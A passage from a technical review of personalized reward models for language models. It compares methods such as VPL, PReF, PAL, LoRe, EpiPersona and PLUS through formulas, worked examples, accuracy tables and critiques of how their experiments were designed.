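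The trained encoder can infer a new persona's $z$ without further training. It never reads the persona's description and only needs to know which comparisons came from the same persona. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, object that this information is often missing and that VPL needs a fixed number of answers from each new user. Persona labels supply the missing information. The fixed number doesn't seem essential, because the encoder in the language experiments uses an attention layer that can combine any number of comparisons, and Poddar and colleagues trained one version on sets of two to eight.

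### Putting personas on the same scale

The fit depends only on the gap between two scores, so a reward model can score two options 100 and 50, or 50 and 0, and fit the comparisons equally well (Poddar et al.). Even the gap is hard to determine if a persona always chooses the same way. A ten-point gap already gives that choice a probability of 99.995%, so a 50-point gap barely improves the fit. The learned rewards can therefore have very different scales for two personas whose choices are equally consistent.

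This is a problem because VPL trains one policy for all personas, $\pi(y\mid x,z)$. Each training step draws a $z$ from the prior and scores the policy's behavior with the reward for that $z$. Personas with large gaps dominate the updates to the shared policy, which may learn little about the others. Scale also matters if training uses a KL penalty with weight $\beta$. The best policy then depends on the reward divided by $\beta$, so multiplying one persona's rewards by ten has the same effect as making the penalty ten times weaker for that persona alone.

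The proposed repair replaces each reward with a win probability:

$$\tilde r(x,y,z) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y,z) - r(x,y',z)\big)\big]$$

This is the average probability that the persona prefers $y$ to another answer $y'$ from the data. If two answers are compared only with each other, scores of 100 and 50 become almost exactly 1 and 0, and so do scores of 50 and 0. Every persona's rewards lie between 0 and 1. The formula is essentially a Borda count computed separately for each persona, so it has the limitations of a Borda count but doesn't merge different personas' preferences.

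Poddar and colleagues trained policies only in simulated control tasks. In one, users want an agent to reach different places in a maze. The policy trained on pooled rewards went to the wrong place, while VPL policies did about as well as an agent with access to the true rewards. Policies trained on win probabilities succeeded more often than those trained on raw rewards. Dividing each persona's rewards by their average worked very badly, and dividing by their maximum worked fairly well.

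The language experiments stop at the reward model and measure only its accuracy.

### Pets and chatbot answers

For a simple test, GPT-4 wrote 100 sentences about each of four pets. Two simulated groups of users both like birds most and rabbits least, but one group prefers dogs to cats and the other the reverse. The encoder receives one to four choices between cats and dogs.

The harder test uses UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores chatbot answers separately on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. Each simulated user type cares about one of these qualities and always prefers the answer that scores higher on it. One version of the test has two user types, helpfulness and honesty, and another has all four.

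These are the reward accuracies with GPT-2, including those of a distributional reward model, which learns a spread of scores but not who holds which view:

| Test data | Pooled | Distributional | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs | 94.9% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Pets, cats against dogs | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback, two types | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.7% |
| UltraFeedback, four types | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

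With the larger Llama 2 7B, VPL reached 76.4% on the two-type data, compared with 47.2% for the pooled model.

The large gain with two types depends on how Poddar and colleagues built the data. They removed every pair on which the types agreed or had no preference, which left about 4,000 of some 64,000. The two types label each remaining pair in opposite ways, so a pooled model can't do better than guessing. On the full dataset, the same improvement might amount to only a few percentage points, depending on how many of the removed pairs were ties. In the four-type version, they removed pairs only if all four types agreed or the type in question had no preference, and the gain was eight points.

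The two-type data also make the encoder's task easy. The two types disagree on every comparison it receives, so one correctly interpreted choice is enough to identify the persona. The result shows that VPL can identify which of two known patterns a persona follows, a much easier task than placing thousands of different people in a continuous space.

For UltraFeedback, Poddar and colleagues also set $\beta_z$ to zero, which switches off the penalty. The experiment is therefore good evidence for conditioning a reward model on encoded choices, but it hardly tests the variational part of the method. Without the penalty, nothing keeps the personas' vectors close to the prior. If a policy were then trained on vectors drawn from the prior, as in the control tasks, those vectors might not correspond to any actual persona.

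Two further checks are more reassuring. When Poddar and colleagues reversed 25% of the choices that the encoder reads at test time, VPL still beat the other models, and longer sets of choices made it more robust, as one would expect from simple voting. If each choice independently points to the right type with 75% probability, the majority of eight choices is right about 93% of the time, counting ties as coin flips. When half of the choices were reversed, they contained no information, and VPL did only as well as the pooled model. Using VPL also did no harm in a dataset with a single user type, where its accuracy was 77.2% and the pooled model's was 77.0%.

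### Choosing what to ask

Some comparisons reveal more than others. Everyone in the Pets data prefers birds to rabbits, so a choice between them reveals nothing about the persona, while one choice between a cat and a dog identifies the group. VPL can look for the questions whose answers $Y$ would provide the most information about $z$:

$$I(z;Y) = H(z) - \mathbb{E}_Y\big[H(z\mid Y)\big]$$

The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty, so the right-hand side is how much the answers reduce uncertainty about $z$ on average. If the two groups are equally common, the cat-and-dog question removes the entire one bit of uncertainty about the group, and the bird-and-rabbit question removes none.

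Poddar and colleagues sample many sets of two to eight questions. They run the encoder on every pattern of answers to each set (256 patterns for eight questions) and keep the most informative set. In the control tasks, questions chosen this way performed as well as twice as many random ones. They didn't test the method on language data. Their calculation treats all patterns of answers as equally likely, which is wrong for birds and rabbits and could make a question look informative because of an answer that nobody would give.

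The search runs once, so every new user gets the same questions. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses each question based on the user's previous answers. Its VPL-style encoder was trained on World Values Survey answers from people in the US and Britain. At each step, the method picks the question expected to reveal the most about the answers it is trying to predict, because some uncertainty about $z$ may not affect them. It stops when the expected information from the best remaining question falls below a set fraction of what was expected from the first.

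On average, VISTA stopped after about 8 of 131 questions and kept 94% of the accuracy gained from a respondent's full set of answers. Two questions were enough for 70%. A standard adaptive test, which places each respondent on a single scale, recovered at most 42%. But even the complete questionnaire seems to add only about three percentage points of accuracy, since VISTA's lead of 1.65 points over the best version of the standard test was about half of the total gain. On PrimeX, a collection of Americans' opinions and beliefs about the world, VISTA stopped after a quarter of the questions with 63% of the gain, which was statistically indistinguishable from the standard test's result.

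Xu and colleagues also used $z$ to change what a language model writes. They trained a small network to convert $z$ into 16 artificial tokens, which they inserted before the prompt of an otherwise unchanged Llama 3 8B. For 686 people in PrimeX, an AI judge decided which side each of the model's free-text opinions took. The opinions matched the person's own survey answer 1.2 percentage points more often than when the model received the average $z$. Agreement fell by 2.1 points where people held the majority view, which implies a gain of about six points in the 39% of cases where they held the minority view. The test did not use the question-selection method, so it is unclear whether eight answers would be enough.

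General questions about values may not show what someone wants from a particular answer. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) therefore presents a system that drafts several answers to the user's prompt, asks the user to compare some of them, and returns one. It also notes that methods that choose questions by their information content often need many questions in practice. The system's drawback is that the user has to answer new questions for every prompt.

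### When the reward model doesn't use $z$

VPL can fail through posterior collapse, in which the encoder gives every persona nearly the same distribution and the reward model scores answers without using $z$, as a pooled reward model would. Kim and Kim found this failure when they trained VPL on language data.

They suggest two causes. First, noisy choices between long texts are hard to compress into one vector, so $z$ is unreliable early in training and the reward model learns to ignore it. Second, the reward model sees the whole prompt and answer, which may be enough to predict most choices. Once $z$ no longer helps prediction, the encoder can eliminate the penalty by giving every persona the prior distribution. But the penalty can't be the only cause, because VPL collapsed on UltraFeedback data with four user types even when $\beta_z$ was $3\times10^{-7}$, which makes the penalty almost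 irrelevant.

A researcher can test for this problem by reversing all of the retiree's choices to create an imaginary persona with the opposite tastes. In Kim and Kim's experiments, a working encoder gave the imaginary persona roughly the opposite mean and the same spread, while a collapsed encoder gave both personas the same distribution. On the Pets data, VPL worked with Llama 3.2 3B and reached 99.7% accuracy, but with the larger Llama 3.1 8B it collapsed in this test and reached only 75.3%.

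Kim and Kim's remedy, swap-guided preference learning, makes the encoder aim for this mirror image during training. If $\mu$ is the mean, $\ell$ is the logarithm of the variance, and the subscript marks the imaginary persona, the additional loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1+\cos(\mu,\mu_{\text{swap}})\big) + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1-\cos(\ell,\ell_{\text{swap}})\big)$$

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so the loss is lowest when the means are opposite and the log-variances point the same way. The number $\eta$ sets the relative weight of the two parts.

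The method has two further components. A series of transformations turns the encoder's bell curve into a more flexible distribution, which can have several peaks. The reward model also uses $z$ to rescale and shift its representation of an answer, whereas VPL simply places $z$ beside it. These are the reward accuracies with Llama 3.1 8B:

| UltraFeedback data | Pooled | VPL | Swap-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
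| Two types | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| Four types | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

The pooled model's 62.6% suggests that this two-type dataset still contains many pairs on which the types agree, so the figures aren't comparable with the 49.8% in the original experiment. On the four-type data, the flexible distribution alone raised accuracy to 59.1%, and adding the mirror-image loss raised it to 62.1%.

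In the two-type case, about 91% of the numbers in VPL's $z$ varied noticeably between personas, so the encoder had not collapsed by Kim and Kim's measure, yet VPL was no more accurate than the pooled model. A latent variable can therefore distinguish personas without improving predictions about them. A more informative test is to swap in another persona's $z$ and check whether accuracy falls, as in the wrong-profile check suggested for PERSONA. When Xu and colleagues did this on the World Values Survey, predictions were 8.7 percentage points more accurate with a respondent's own $z$ than with somebody else's. Their encoder includes swap-guided training and adjusts each respondent's $z$ with 100 small optimization steps on the answers that person has given.

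The fix works less well with very few choices. With Llama 3.2 3B, Kim and Kim report 61.6% accuracy on the four-type data in their normal setup, which allows up to eight comparisons per persona. With two to four comparisons, accuracy is 58.1%, about one point better than the pooled model.

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, blame the collapse on inferring each user's tastes in isolation. They replace the single bell curve in the prior with a mixture of several, each representing a preference style learned from all users. A new user with few comparisons can then start near a common style. Their encoder also produces a separate bell curve for each comparison and combines them like this:

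$$\mu_u = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \sigma_u^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}$$

The method gives clear comparisons more weight than ambiguous ones, and its uncertainty shrinks with each additional comparison. It predicted preferences better than VPL on all three datasets that Lee and colleagues tried. Kalra and colleagues also saw collapse outside text, when they trained VPL on control tasks with many possible states and long sequences of actions.

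### Shared codewords and real conversations

*EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that a single vector can mix a person's lasting tastes with the effects of the conversation in which they made their choices. For example, someone who picks a short answer about train times may like short answers in general or may just be in a hurry.

EpiPersona represents a person by several entries from a shared codebook:

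1. A language model reads each past comparison with an instruction to identify the lasting preference behind the choice. It produces a vector, not a written explanation.
2. The system compresses these vectors and replaces each result $w$ with the closest of $K$ codewords, the one that minimizes $\lVert w - c_k\rVert$. On PRISM, $K$ is 256.
3. The reward model reads the person's codewords together with the current conversation and a possible answer, and outputs a score.

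Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss and adjusts the codebook at the same time. A user who likes direct answers at work and another who likes them when shopping could share a codeword, so each would benefit from the other's data. The codebook can also collapse, so that nearly everyone ends up with the same few codewords. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a loss that rewards using the codewords evenly. The share of codewords in use stayed above 30% with this loss and repeatedly fell below 10% without it.

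PRISM is a much harder test than UltraFeedback because real people made the choices. None of the people in the test set appear in the training set, and the model has to predict choices in conversations it hasn't seen. The test set has about 3,000 comparisons, and the 95% confidence intervals are roughly ±1.5 to ±1.8 percentage points.

| Reward model | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 56.6% | 57.1% |
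| VPL | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| EpiPersona | 60.2% | 58.5% |

EpiPersona scores 3.7 points higher than the pooled model with the smaller language model and 1.4 points higher with the larger one, where the confidence intervals overlap. With the larger model, it leads VPL by only 0.3 points. Zhang and colleagues also report that EpiPersona has the best accuracy on Arena, another dataset of real users' choices, but with only 284 test comparisons, the intervals are too wide to rank the methods.

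The gap between these results and the 25-point gain on UltraFeedback is unsurprising, because PRISM was not filtered to keep only the comparisons that divide people, and real people don't choose by a single fixed score. Some of their choices may also depend on things that earlier comparisons can't reveal.

In a second version of EpiPersona, a language model uses the codewords and the conversation to write a description of what the user probably wants, and an AI judge uses the description to predict the choice. On PRISM, the judge was right 59.4% of the time, compared with 57.6% without the codebook and 56.3% without any information about the user. When the current conversation differed greatly from the user's earlier ones, this version's accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points, while that of two methods that summarize the user in text fell by 14 and 18. This supports the claim that the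 codewords carry over to new topics, but it doesn't prove that they represent lasting traits. The training loss only rewards correct predictions and even use of the codebook, so a codeword could just as well stand for a subject that certain people like to discuss.

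## Building each persona's reward from shared components

VPL's reward model can use a persona's vector in any way that fits the data. Personalization via reward factorization (PReF), which Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues developed in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, fixes what the numbers mean. They are the persona's weights on the shared base scores:

$$r_p(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_p^j\,\phi^j(x,y) = \lambda_p^\top\phi(x,y)$$

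The base reward functions $\phi^1,\dots,\phi^J$ are the outputs of a single neural network that takes the prompt and the answer as input. Only the weights $\lambda_p$ differ between personas, so adding a persona requires estimating $J$ numbers (six or eight in the experiments) without training a new model.

The two answers about car-free streets differ on two invented components: how strongly they favor pedestrians and how many practical exceptions they allow. The answer that closes many more streets scores two points higher on the first and one point lower on the second, so its difference from the other answer is $(2,-1)$.

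| | Retiree | Delivery driver |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | $(1,\ 0.5)$ | $(-0.5,\ 1)$ |
| Difference in reward | $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$ | $-1 - 1 = -2$ |
| Probability of preferring the first answer | 82% | 12% |

If the two personas supply the same number of comparisons, a pooled model learns the average, 47%, which is almost a tie. The factorized model keeps both preferences and needs only two numbers per persona.

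### Learning the components from a table of choices

In practice nobody specifies the components in advance. Shenfeld and colleagues arrange the data as a table $A$ with a row for each persona and a column for each pair of answers. An entry is 1 if the persona preferred the first answer and 0 if it preferred the second. The AI judge saw each pair in both orders, so an entry can also be 0.5. If the columns of $\Lambda$ hold the personas' weights and the columns of $\Phi$ hold the component differences for each pair, the model assumes that the table is a noisy record of the probabilities

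$$P = \sigma\big(\Lambda^\top\Phi\big)$$

with $\sigma$ applied to each entry. Both $\Lambda$ and $\Phi$ are unknown, and they appear as a product, which makes training sensitive to its starting point. For example, if all weights and all component differences start at zero, every prediction is 50%, and changing either one has no effect while the other stays at zero. Training therefore has three steps:

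1. Singular value decomposition splits the table into patterns, each with one number per persona and one per pair, and orders them by how much of the table they explain. Keeping the $J$ strongest gives $A \approx USV^\top$. The initial weights are $US^{1/2}$, and the initial component differences are $S^{1/2}V^\top$.
2. The neural network learns to reproduce these component differences from the text of the prompts and answers, so that it can also score new ones.
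3. Training then adjusts the network and the weights together, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model.

The first step is only approximate, because it treats zeros and ones as if they were the underlying quantities, but it still helps. When Shenfeld and colleagues started from random weights instead, results varied much more across ten random seeds, especially for new users.

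The solution is also not unique. For any invertible matrix $R$,

$$\Lambda^\top\Phi = \big(\Lambda^\top R^{-1}\big)\big(R\,\Phi\big)$$

so the components can change without affecting a single prediction, as long as the weights change to compensate. In the example, one could replace the two components with their sum and their difference. The answers then differ by $(1, 3)$ instead of $(2,-1)$, the retiree's weights become $(0.75,\ 0.25)$ and the driver's become $(0.25,\ -0.75)$. The differences in reward are still 1.5 and −2. But the personas now have weights of the same sign on the first component, where they previously had opposite ones. A weight therefore doesn't show how much a persona cares about anything in particular.

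Because of the freedom to rescale, either the weights or the base scores tended to become very large. Shenfeld and colleagues added a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which made training more stable. The penalty doesn't determine a single set of axes, since rotating all the weight vectors leaves their lengths unchanged.

To interpret the result anyway, they found the directions in which the answers' base scores varied most and had GPT-4 label each direction from the answers at its two extremes. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which closely resemble traits used to build the data. This suggests that the components together capture those traits, but the labeled directions are one convenient choice of axes among many.

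### Why several personas must judge the same pair

The method depends on overlap between the rows of the table. PRISM's participants held their own conversations, so two people rarely compared the same two answers. If the retiree judges a pair about streets and the driver judges a pair about parking fees, the table contains no evidence of whether they would have disagreed about either. If every pair has only one judge, a single base function can fit all the choices by scoring the preferred answer in each pair higher, with the same weights for everyone.

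Shenfeld and colleagues therefore kept PRISM's participant profiles and prompts but replaced the judgments. They selected 2,262 divisive prompts and paired an existing answer to each with a version rewritten for a random participant. Following PERSONA's protocol, they then had GPT-4o choose between the two answers in the role of 50 different participants. The resulting choices, roughly 110,000 in all, fill only about 3% of the table of participants and pairs. Any two simulated participants share just two or three pairs on average, but because each judges about 75 pairs, each overlaps slightly with many others.

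A network that scores text gives similar scores to similar answers, which can supply some indirect overlap. Factorization on the original PRISM data is therefore possible in principle, but the components depend heavily on which answers the network treats as similar.

### Choosing questions for a new persona

Once the components are fixed, finding a new persona's weights is a logistic regression with a single best solution. PReF tries to ask as few questions as possible by picking response pairs for which the current uncertainty about the weights makes the persona's choice most uncertain.

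Write $d_s$ for the component difference in question $s$ and $\hat\lambda$ for the current estimate of the weights. The information collected so far is

$$H = \sum_s \sigma'\big(\hat\lambda^\top d_s\big)\,d_s d_s^\top + \nu I$$

where $\nu$ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. The slope $\sigma'$ is highest, at 0.25, when the model expects an even choice, so answers that were nearly certain in advance add little. The uncertainty of a possible next question with difference $d$ is proportional to $\sqrt{d^\top H^{-1} d}$.

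Suppose the retiree has answered four questions with a difference of $(1, 0)$ and picked each side twice, so her estimated weights are zero. With $\nu = 0.25$, $H$ has 1.25 and 0.25 on its diagonal. Another question with the same difference has an uncertainty of 0.89, while one with a difference of $(0, 1)$ has an uncertainty of 2, so PReF next selects a question about the second component. It can also generate two new answers that differ in the most uncertain direction.

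On simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way predicted preferences as well as more than 40 random ones. A separate reward model for each user needed over 500 comparisons, about 25 times as much data as PReF. On the relabeled PRISM data, with 40 answers per user, using more than six base functions improved results only a little. That number may reflect GPT-4o more than people, though, because GPT-4o played all 1,500 participants and probably varied its choices in fewer ways than they would.

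### From weights to answers

PReF doesn't change the language model's parameters and instead applies the persona's reward while generating an answer. The simplest way is best-of-$N$ sampling, in which the language model generates $N$ answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward. If three answers have component scores of $(2,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,2)$, the retiree's rewards are 2, 0.5 and 0, and the driver's are −1, 1 and 2.5, so the retiree gets the first answer and the driver gets the third. The other method that Shenfeld and colleagues used, value-augmented sampling, raises the probability, during generation, of words likely to lead to a high reward.

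The tests of PReF used two datasets with simulated users. The first, Attributes, has seven opposing pairs of traits, such as verbose and concise or formal and informal. Each user prefers two traits from different pairs, which gives 84 combinations, and the users for all 84 judged the same 100 pairs of answers. The second is the relabeled PRISM data. The tests on both datasets used new users and new prompts.

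With fewer than ten answers from a new user, PReF's AUROC was 10–15% higher than a pooled reward model's. Its win rate against the original language model's responses was also higher than with a pooled reward, by over 25% on Attributes and about 10% on PRISM. PRISM's participants had written instructions describing how they wanted a chatbot to behave, so Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with giving the language model those instructions. The instructions produced a win rate of 61.9%, compared with 76.7% for PReF after five choices and 80.2% after ten.

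In these tests, AI judges playing the participants supplied both the training choices and the verdicts. PReF could therefore learn the judges' habits, which the participants' own instructions could not reflect. This somewhat favors PReF in the comparison, and the results don't show which answers the participants themselves would have liked.

A study with real people is more informative. Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 volunteers, but broke down the results for only 25. All were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. Each volunteer compared two answers to each of 30 prompts. The system used the first 15 choices to estimate the person's weights on the components from Attributes, and the last 15 to test the estimate. The volunteers were not told about the switch. In the test, they chose between GPT-4o's default answer and a revision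 of it, which the system picked from a large pool of revisions with random traits.

The personalized answer won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%. So components learned entirely from an AI judge's role-play were useful for real people after 15 choices. But the study lacks a control in which the system picks a revision with a pooled reward or with another volunteer's weights. The volunteers may have preferred some revisions for reasons unrelated to their individual tastes. They may also have had similar tastes, since they came from two neighboring universities. All the components concern style, so the result provides no evidence about disagreements like the one about car-free streets.

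### Measuring the distance from an ideal answer

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, start from a different picture, in which each persona has an ideal answer and prefers whatever comes closest to it. They place a persona's ideal $a_p$ among $K$ shared prototypes $m_1,\dots,m_K$:

$$r_p(x,y) = -\big\lVert f(x,y) - f(a_p)\big\rVert^2,\qquad a_p = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_p^k\,m_k$$

The weights are nonnegative and add up to one. The network $f$ learns which answers people regard as similar. A second version lets the ideal depend on the prompt and measures similarity by angle instead of distance.

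An ideal point looks like a better way to represent someone who wants a moderate amount of something. Say $f$ measures only length, in hundreds of words, and a persona's ideal is 2. Answers of 150 and 300 words then score −0.25 and −1. But if $\ell$ is the length and $a$ the ideal, the score is

$$-(\ell - a)^2 = -\ell^2 + 2a\ell - a^2$$

The last term is the same for every answer, so it cancels in any comparison. The rest is a weighted sum of two components, $\ell^2$ with the same weight for everyone and $\ell$ with a weight of $2a$, so the two approaches are more similar than they look. The same reduction to a weighted sum works whenever $f$ is linear, and Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) show in *LoRe* that PAL's second version is also a special case of the weighted sum.

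Chen and colleagues tested PAL on summaries of Reddit posts with artificial preferences, where a majority always prefers the longer summary and a minority the shorter one. With two prototypes, reward accuracy was 92.8% for people in the training data and 91.6% for new people who had each made ten choices. A personalized form of DPO reached 91.1% for people in the training data but only about 55% for new people, because it treats all new people alike.

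Real choices between AI-generated images gave no evidence of distinct tastes. PAL was more accurate than the best earlier model even with a single prototype, so personalization can't explain the improvement. Chen and colleagues suspect that strict instructions to the judges had removed much of the disagreement. They also tested PAL on data with exactly the structure it assumes, adding red and blue filters to the images and creating one group that liked red and another that liked blue. PAL's accuracy on this test was 95.2%, compared with 75.4% for a pooled model.

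They also prove a bound on the extra error for new people, assuming a linear $f$ and random comparisons. Apart from constants and logarithms, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2 + DK^2}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{m}}$$

where $D$ is the number of values that represent an answer, $N$ is the number of people in the training data and $m$ is the number of choices each person makes. The second term explains the appeal of shared components: the number of choices that a new person has to make grows with $K$, which is small, and not with $D$. The first term is less encouraging. If $D$ is 1,000, it becomes small only with well over a million people, so the theorem guarantees little for datasets of the current size.

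On the Attributes data, Shenfeld and colleagues report scores of 83% for PReF, 80% for VPL and 59% for PAL after ten answers from a new user. After 20 answers, the scores were 85%, 80% and 61%. They describe the scores as AUROC in one place and as win rates in another. VPL matched PReF after five answers but then stopped improving.

### When each person makes only a few choices

LoRe uses the same weighted sum as PReF, with more restrictions. It takes an already trained reward model, which turns each answer into 4,096 numbers, and learns only a linear map from those numbers to the base scores. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one. Bose and colleagues fit the map and the weights together by maximum likelihood. For each new person, they estimate only the weights.

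In the PersonalLLM dataset, each simulated user scores answers with a random mixture of ten reward models. When most users closely followed one of the ten, LoRe's accuracy was 93.8% and the pooled model's was 86.4%. Here again, the simulation uses the formula that LoRe assumes. On real judgments of Reddit summaries by 40 people, LoRe led by 5.6 percentage points with 100 comparisons per person in the training data, and by 2.8 with 150.

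Bose and colleagues also used PRISM's original human choices, with fewer than four training examples per person. They used the finished reward model to relate answers from different conversations. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) later ran the same comparison in *One Adapts to Any* and added their own method, meta reward modeling. The table shows reward accuracy on PRISM for people in the training data and for new people.

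| Reward model | Bose and colleagues, training / new | Cai and colleagues, training / new |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 64.0% / 61.0% | 64.3% / 64.2% |
| VPL | 64.6% / 58.2% | 64.6% / 64.0% |
| PAL | 70.8% / 59.0% | 61.7% / 61.4% |
| LoRe | 71.0% / 71.0% | 63.0% / 63.1% |
| Meta reward modeling | | 64.8% / 64.9% |

LoRe's large advantage disappeared in the second run, although both teams used nearly the same selection of people and averaged over 20 random splits.

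Meta reward modeling addresses the risk of fitting a person's weights to only a few choices. It learns shared starting weights that should give good predictions after a single training step. During training, it repeatedly takes one person's data, adjusts the weights on a tenth of it, and measures the error on the rest. It then updates the starting weights and the base functions to reduce that error.

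For example, let the starting weights be $(0.5, 0.5)$ and the difference between two answers $(2,-1)$, so the predicted probability of choosing the first answer is 62%. If the first answer is chosen, one update with a step size of 0.5 moves the weights to about $(0.88, 0.31)$ and raises the prediction to 81%. If the second is chosen instead, the weights move to about $(-0.12, 0.81)$ and the prediction falls to 26%. A good starting point helps such an update also predict choices between other pairs of answers.

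The gain over the pooled model was about half a percentage point on PRISM, or one point with a newer underlying reward model, and one to two points on the Reddit summaries. The starting weights seem to matter, since accuracy on PRISM fell to 63.1% without this form of training, below the pooled model. Using more than two base functions made hardly any difference.

Cai and colleagues also give more weight in training to people whose choices are hard to predict. This raised accuracy for the tenth of people with the lowest accuracy by less than one percentage point, to 37.9%. Chance may largely explain why this figure is below 50%. If the model were 65% accurate for everyone and each person had ten test comparisons, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 37%.

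PAL, LoRe and meta reward modeling only predict choices. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) disputes the common assumption that a better personalized reward model leads to a better policy.

### Tastes outside the shared components

A persona may care about something that no component measures. If two answers have the same base scores, PReF gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, whatever the persona's weights. Asking more questions doesn't help, and the method for choosing questions won't reveal the gap, because it is based only on uncertainty about the existing components.

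A missing component can also lead to a wrong explanation of someone's choices. Suppose the retiree mainly wants places to sit, which no component measures, and the answers that mention benches also tend to allow more exceptions. Her estimated weight on exceptions will rise, and the system will seem to predict her choices well as long as the two features appear together. But it may then favor answers with generous exceptions for delivery vans and no benches.

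Restricting the weights, as PAL does, also limits a persona's ideal to points between the prototypes. If the two prototypes have ideal lengths of 100 and 400 words, a persona that prefers 600 gets an ideal of 400. The model then predicts a 98% chance that it will choose a 400-word answer over a 600-word one, when the persona would almost always choose the longer answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL won't generalize to people outside the range of its prototypes, and suggest adding prototypes over time.

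LoRe has a similar limit on rewards. Because its weights are positive and add up to one, a persona's lead for an answer always lies between the smallest and largest leads on the base functions. In the car-free streets example, LoRe cannot reproduce the driver's lead of −2 with the same two components. The closest it could get is −1, which raises his predicted probability of choosing the first answer from 12% to 27%. If every base function scores the same answer higher, no persona can prefer the other, so LoRe can represent opposite tastes only by learning a separate component for each side.

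The decomposition is most likely to lose rare tastes, because it keeps the patterns that explain the most variation in the table. A taste shared by ten personas explains about a tenth as much as an equally strong one shared by 100. Factorization should work well for a minority whose preferences differ from the majority's only in degree, but a minority that cares about something else entirely may lose its component before training has properly begun. This could have affected some volunteers in the PReF study. A number of them almost always preferred the personalized answers, while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the components covered too few attributes to improve on the default answer for everyone.

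A developer can check for this problem by asking a persona to judge the same pairs again. If the repeated choices agree but the model still predicts them no better than chance, the persona has a stable preference that the components don't capture. To add a component for that preference, the developer needs judgments of the same pairs from several personas that share it and several that don't.

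## Describing the persona in text

If the retiree mainly wants places to sit and none of PReF's components measures that, PReF can't represent her preference. A reward model can instead read a description of her, which takes the place of VPL's vector $z$. This model isn't limited to a fixed set of components, because a developer can add "wants more benches" to the text.

The language model inside the reward model also contains a lot of information about people before it is trained on any comparisons. For example, it may already associate a need for benches with an interest in smooth pavements. An AI judge needs no extra training. The judge's prompt in EpiPersona, from Zhang and colleagues, gives the profile after the line "The user you are judging for has the following preference profile".

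The difficulty is to write a description that contains whatever will matter for the next choice.

### Summaries that predict choices

Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, train a language model to write the description. Their method, preference learning using summarization (PLUS), repeats four steps:

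1. A summarizer reads a user's past conversations and writes a short description.
2. A reward model reads the description and scores the two answers in another of the user's comparisons. The logarithm of the probability it gives to the user's actual choice is the summarizer's reward.
3. Reinforcement learning makes descriptions with high rewards more likely.
4. The reward model trains on the same comparisons and descriptions with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

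Suppose the description "wants more places to sit" leads the reward model to score the retiree's chosen answer two points above the other. The summarizer's reward is then $\log\sigma(2)$, or about −0.13. The description "likes helpful answers" might leave the two answers tied, for a reward of −0.69. The first description earns the higher reward without anyone having to specify in advance what a good description contains.

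The table shows reward accuracy for a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters. In the last column, the reward model reads a true statement of what the user values or, for PRISM, the user's own survey ratings of qualities such as factuality and creativity.

| Test data | Pooled | VPL | Past choices in the prompt | Untrained summarizer | PLUS | Stated preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, cats against dogs | 44.2% | 100% | 100% | 96.2% | 99.8% | 100% |
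| UltraFeedback, two types | 58.1% | 58.4% | 59.6% | 59.9% | 69.4% | 69.1% |
| UltraFeedback, four types | 53.5% | 54.2% | 57.2% | 56.9% | 62.1% | 70.6% |
| PRISM, new conversations | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.1% | 61.3% | 62.9% | 62.6% |

With two user types, PLUS does as well as a reward model that knows the user's type. Training the summarizer together with the reward model gave 69.9% accuracy, compared with 59.3% when GPT-4o, without this training, wrote the descriptions for a larger reward model. With four types, the difference was less than two points. The untrained summarizer often focused on the wrong trait. In Pets, it said one user liked short, factual information and left out which animal the user preferred.

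The gain on real people is much smaller. PLUS beat the pooled model by three points on PRISM, but a distributional reward model, which has no information about the user, reached 61.8%.

Results for new users differ between datasets. Nam and colleagues trained on preferences between cats and dogs, then tested on users choosing between birds and rabbits. PLUS was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 72.5% for putting past choices in the prompt and 44.8% for VPL. The untrained summarizer reached 85.8%, so most of the advantage over VPL comes from describing users in text, which a language model can apply to animals absent from the preference data. On new PRISM users, however, they report that PLUS and the other personalized reward models performed poorly.

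In the most striking PLUS result, GPT-4o answered questions from 308 new PRISM users with and without each user's PLUS description, and the personalized answers won 72% to 28%. The answers were judged by a reward model that takes the users' survey ratings as input, and no person compared them. On PRISM's real choices, such a model was right only 62.6% of the time. The test also lacks a control in which GPT-4o gets a different user's description. Many of the published descriptions call for detailed, balanced answers, which might win for almost anyone.

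A test with real choices supports this suspicion. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, predicted new users' choices correctly 65.9% of the time without a description and 72.1% with one. The stronger GPT-4.1 was correct 74.35% of the time in both cases.

### Training a policy on examples

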